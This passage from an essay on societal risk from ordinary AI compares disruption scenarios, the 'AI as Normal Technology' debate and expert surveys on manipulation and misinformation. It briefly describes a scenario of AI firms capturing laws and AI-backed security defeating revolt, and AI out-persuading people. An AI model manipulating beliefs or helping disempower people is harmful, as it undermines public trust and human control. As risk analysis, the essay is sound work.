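The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests, and her diagram of the accumulative route allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that AI companies would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. But their scenario relies on an AI-enhanced security force to defeat outright revolt, and that would require AI of far more than ordinary ability. With weaker AI, rulers would still depend on people who can change sides, so resistance is a much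 better reason for optimism about ordinary AI than about the AI in their scenario.

Resistance to AI can itself disrupt society. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect superhuman AI, whether or not it ever arrives. He imagines a conflict between a bloc whose income depends on AI and a bloc that has lost work or freedom to it, and he thinks it could turn violent. Such political violence would be a large disruption, and AI's reputation could be enough to cause it, whatever the technology's actual ability. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, and his historical cases give mixed evidence. The Luddites caused fear and destruction, but the direct effects of their revolt didn't last long.

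### The reply that AI is a normal technology

The best-known case for expecting adaptation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They accept that AI can do systemic harm without becoming superintelligent, including mass job losses in some occupations, more inequality, a weaker free press, less social trust and the erosion of democracy. They regard these harms as large but less than catastrophic, and as more important than superintelligence if AI is a normal technology.

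The argument for slow change rests on the difference between inventing something and using it. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method such as a language model, the development of products built on it, their early adoption, and the later adaptation of people's habits and organisations. Each stage takes time, and hospitals and power companies are especially slow because mistakes there are dangerous. The essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though most used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours.

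Since then, adoption has been fast by historical standards. By OpenAI's count, the number of people using ChatGPT each week doubled between February and October 2025. This doesn't clearly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their timescale concerns changes like reorganising a hospital, which is much harder than downloading an app. But while slow adoption protects a control room, anyone can send an AI-written letter to a regulator, or a made-up citation to a court, without waiting for the regulator or court to adopt AI. Their argument is therefore a good reason to doubt the last third of *Slopworld*, but a weak reason to doubt that institutions will receive more text than they can handle.

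Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience over restrictions on AI itself, and believe that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse harms. The small model above supports their view. If society repairs damage 50% faster (r = 0.6 instead of 0.4) while the harm from AI stays at 9 points a year, the shock needed to cause a collapse rises from 32 points to 63.

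However, resilience needs funding, and a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, describes governments as reluctant to invest in it so far.

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" describes what they expect as the median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it. Their view is therefore compatible with a higher risk of catastrophe than the word "normal" suggests. Someone could agree with their median and still believe there was a 10% chance of disaster, just as people buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down.

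### Whether AI will stay ordinary for long enough

Other critics doubt that ordinary AI will last long enough to matter. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years and soon be able to do things their argument treats as out of reach. Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, thought even in 2020 that persuasion tools probably mattered less than alignment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that gradual early effects don't prove that a technology is normal, since an abnormal one would have them too.

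If this is right, the accumulative route may be too slow. The collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario happens in 2040, several years after the latest date the AI Futures Project gives for self-improvement to begin. The systems that out-argued champion debaters in 2026 are well beyond ordinary at persuasion, at least at full speed, so the period when the best AI was only ordinary at it may be over.

But people don't use only the best AI, and small free models stay in circulation after better ones appear. Ordinary AI can also make the later danger worse, because, as Kokotajlo argued, a society it had already weakened would handle AI safety worse. So the objection is a good reason to think ordinary AI won't be the greatest danger, but it doesn't show that ordinary AI is harmless in the meantime. The objection also depends on a forecast, and if self-improvement stalls, society will have many more years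 of cheap and fairly capable AI to cope with.

### What experts say they are worried about

Since scenarios can't supply probabilities, people often turn to expert opinion. Three sources are especially prominent, and they asked quite different questions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is a review of published evidence rather than a survey. Its more than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that in experiments AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, and that people use AI for manipulation in the real world, though not yet widely. They thought such manipulation could increase as AI improves, but gave no probability that it will cause a large disruption. The report came out four months before the first results in which AI beat elite debaters, so its comparison with human writers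 is already somewhat dated.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* is based on a survey of more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They rated the likely severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over the next two years, after economic conflict between states, and fourth over the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

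Respondents ranked the risks by severity, so a high rank doesn't mean they thought a risk was likely to cause a crisis. In answer to another question in the same survey, only about 7% chose misinformation as the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. The category also covers all false information, whether people or AI wrote it. The ranks don't show how much the risks differ in severity, so the second-worst risk may be almost as bad as the first or much less severe.

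In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. Of the respondents, 86% chose substantial or extreme concern for AI making it easy to spread false information, for example through deepfakes, and 79% did for the manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion.

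Those figures are high, but the first scenario had arguably already happened. AI makes it easy to spread false information, and a respondent could find that very worrying without believing that it changes elections. The respondents were experts in building AI, not necessarily in how voters or courts respond to it. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply, although AI Impacts tried to limit this by not revealing the topic in detail beforehand.

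A researcher's level of concern reflects both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, so it doesn't reveal the probability they assign to it. A researcher might be extremely concerned about a disaster with a 1% probability because it would kill millions of people, and equally concerned about a nuisance that is certain to happen. Researchers in the same survey who were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, gave a median answer of 5%.

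A forecast needs an event, a deadline and a probability. For example, researchers could ask for the probability that, before the end of 2030, a national court will suspend new civil cases for at least a month because of AI-written filings. After a few dozen such questions, they could check the answers against what happened and see whose judgement deserved attention. None of the three sources asked for a probability of lasting disruption from AI of ordinary ability.
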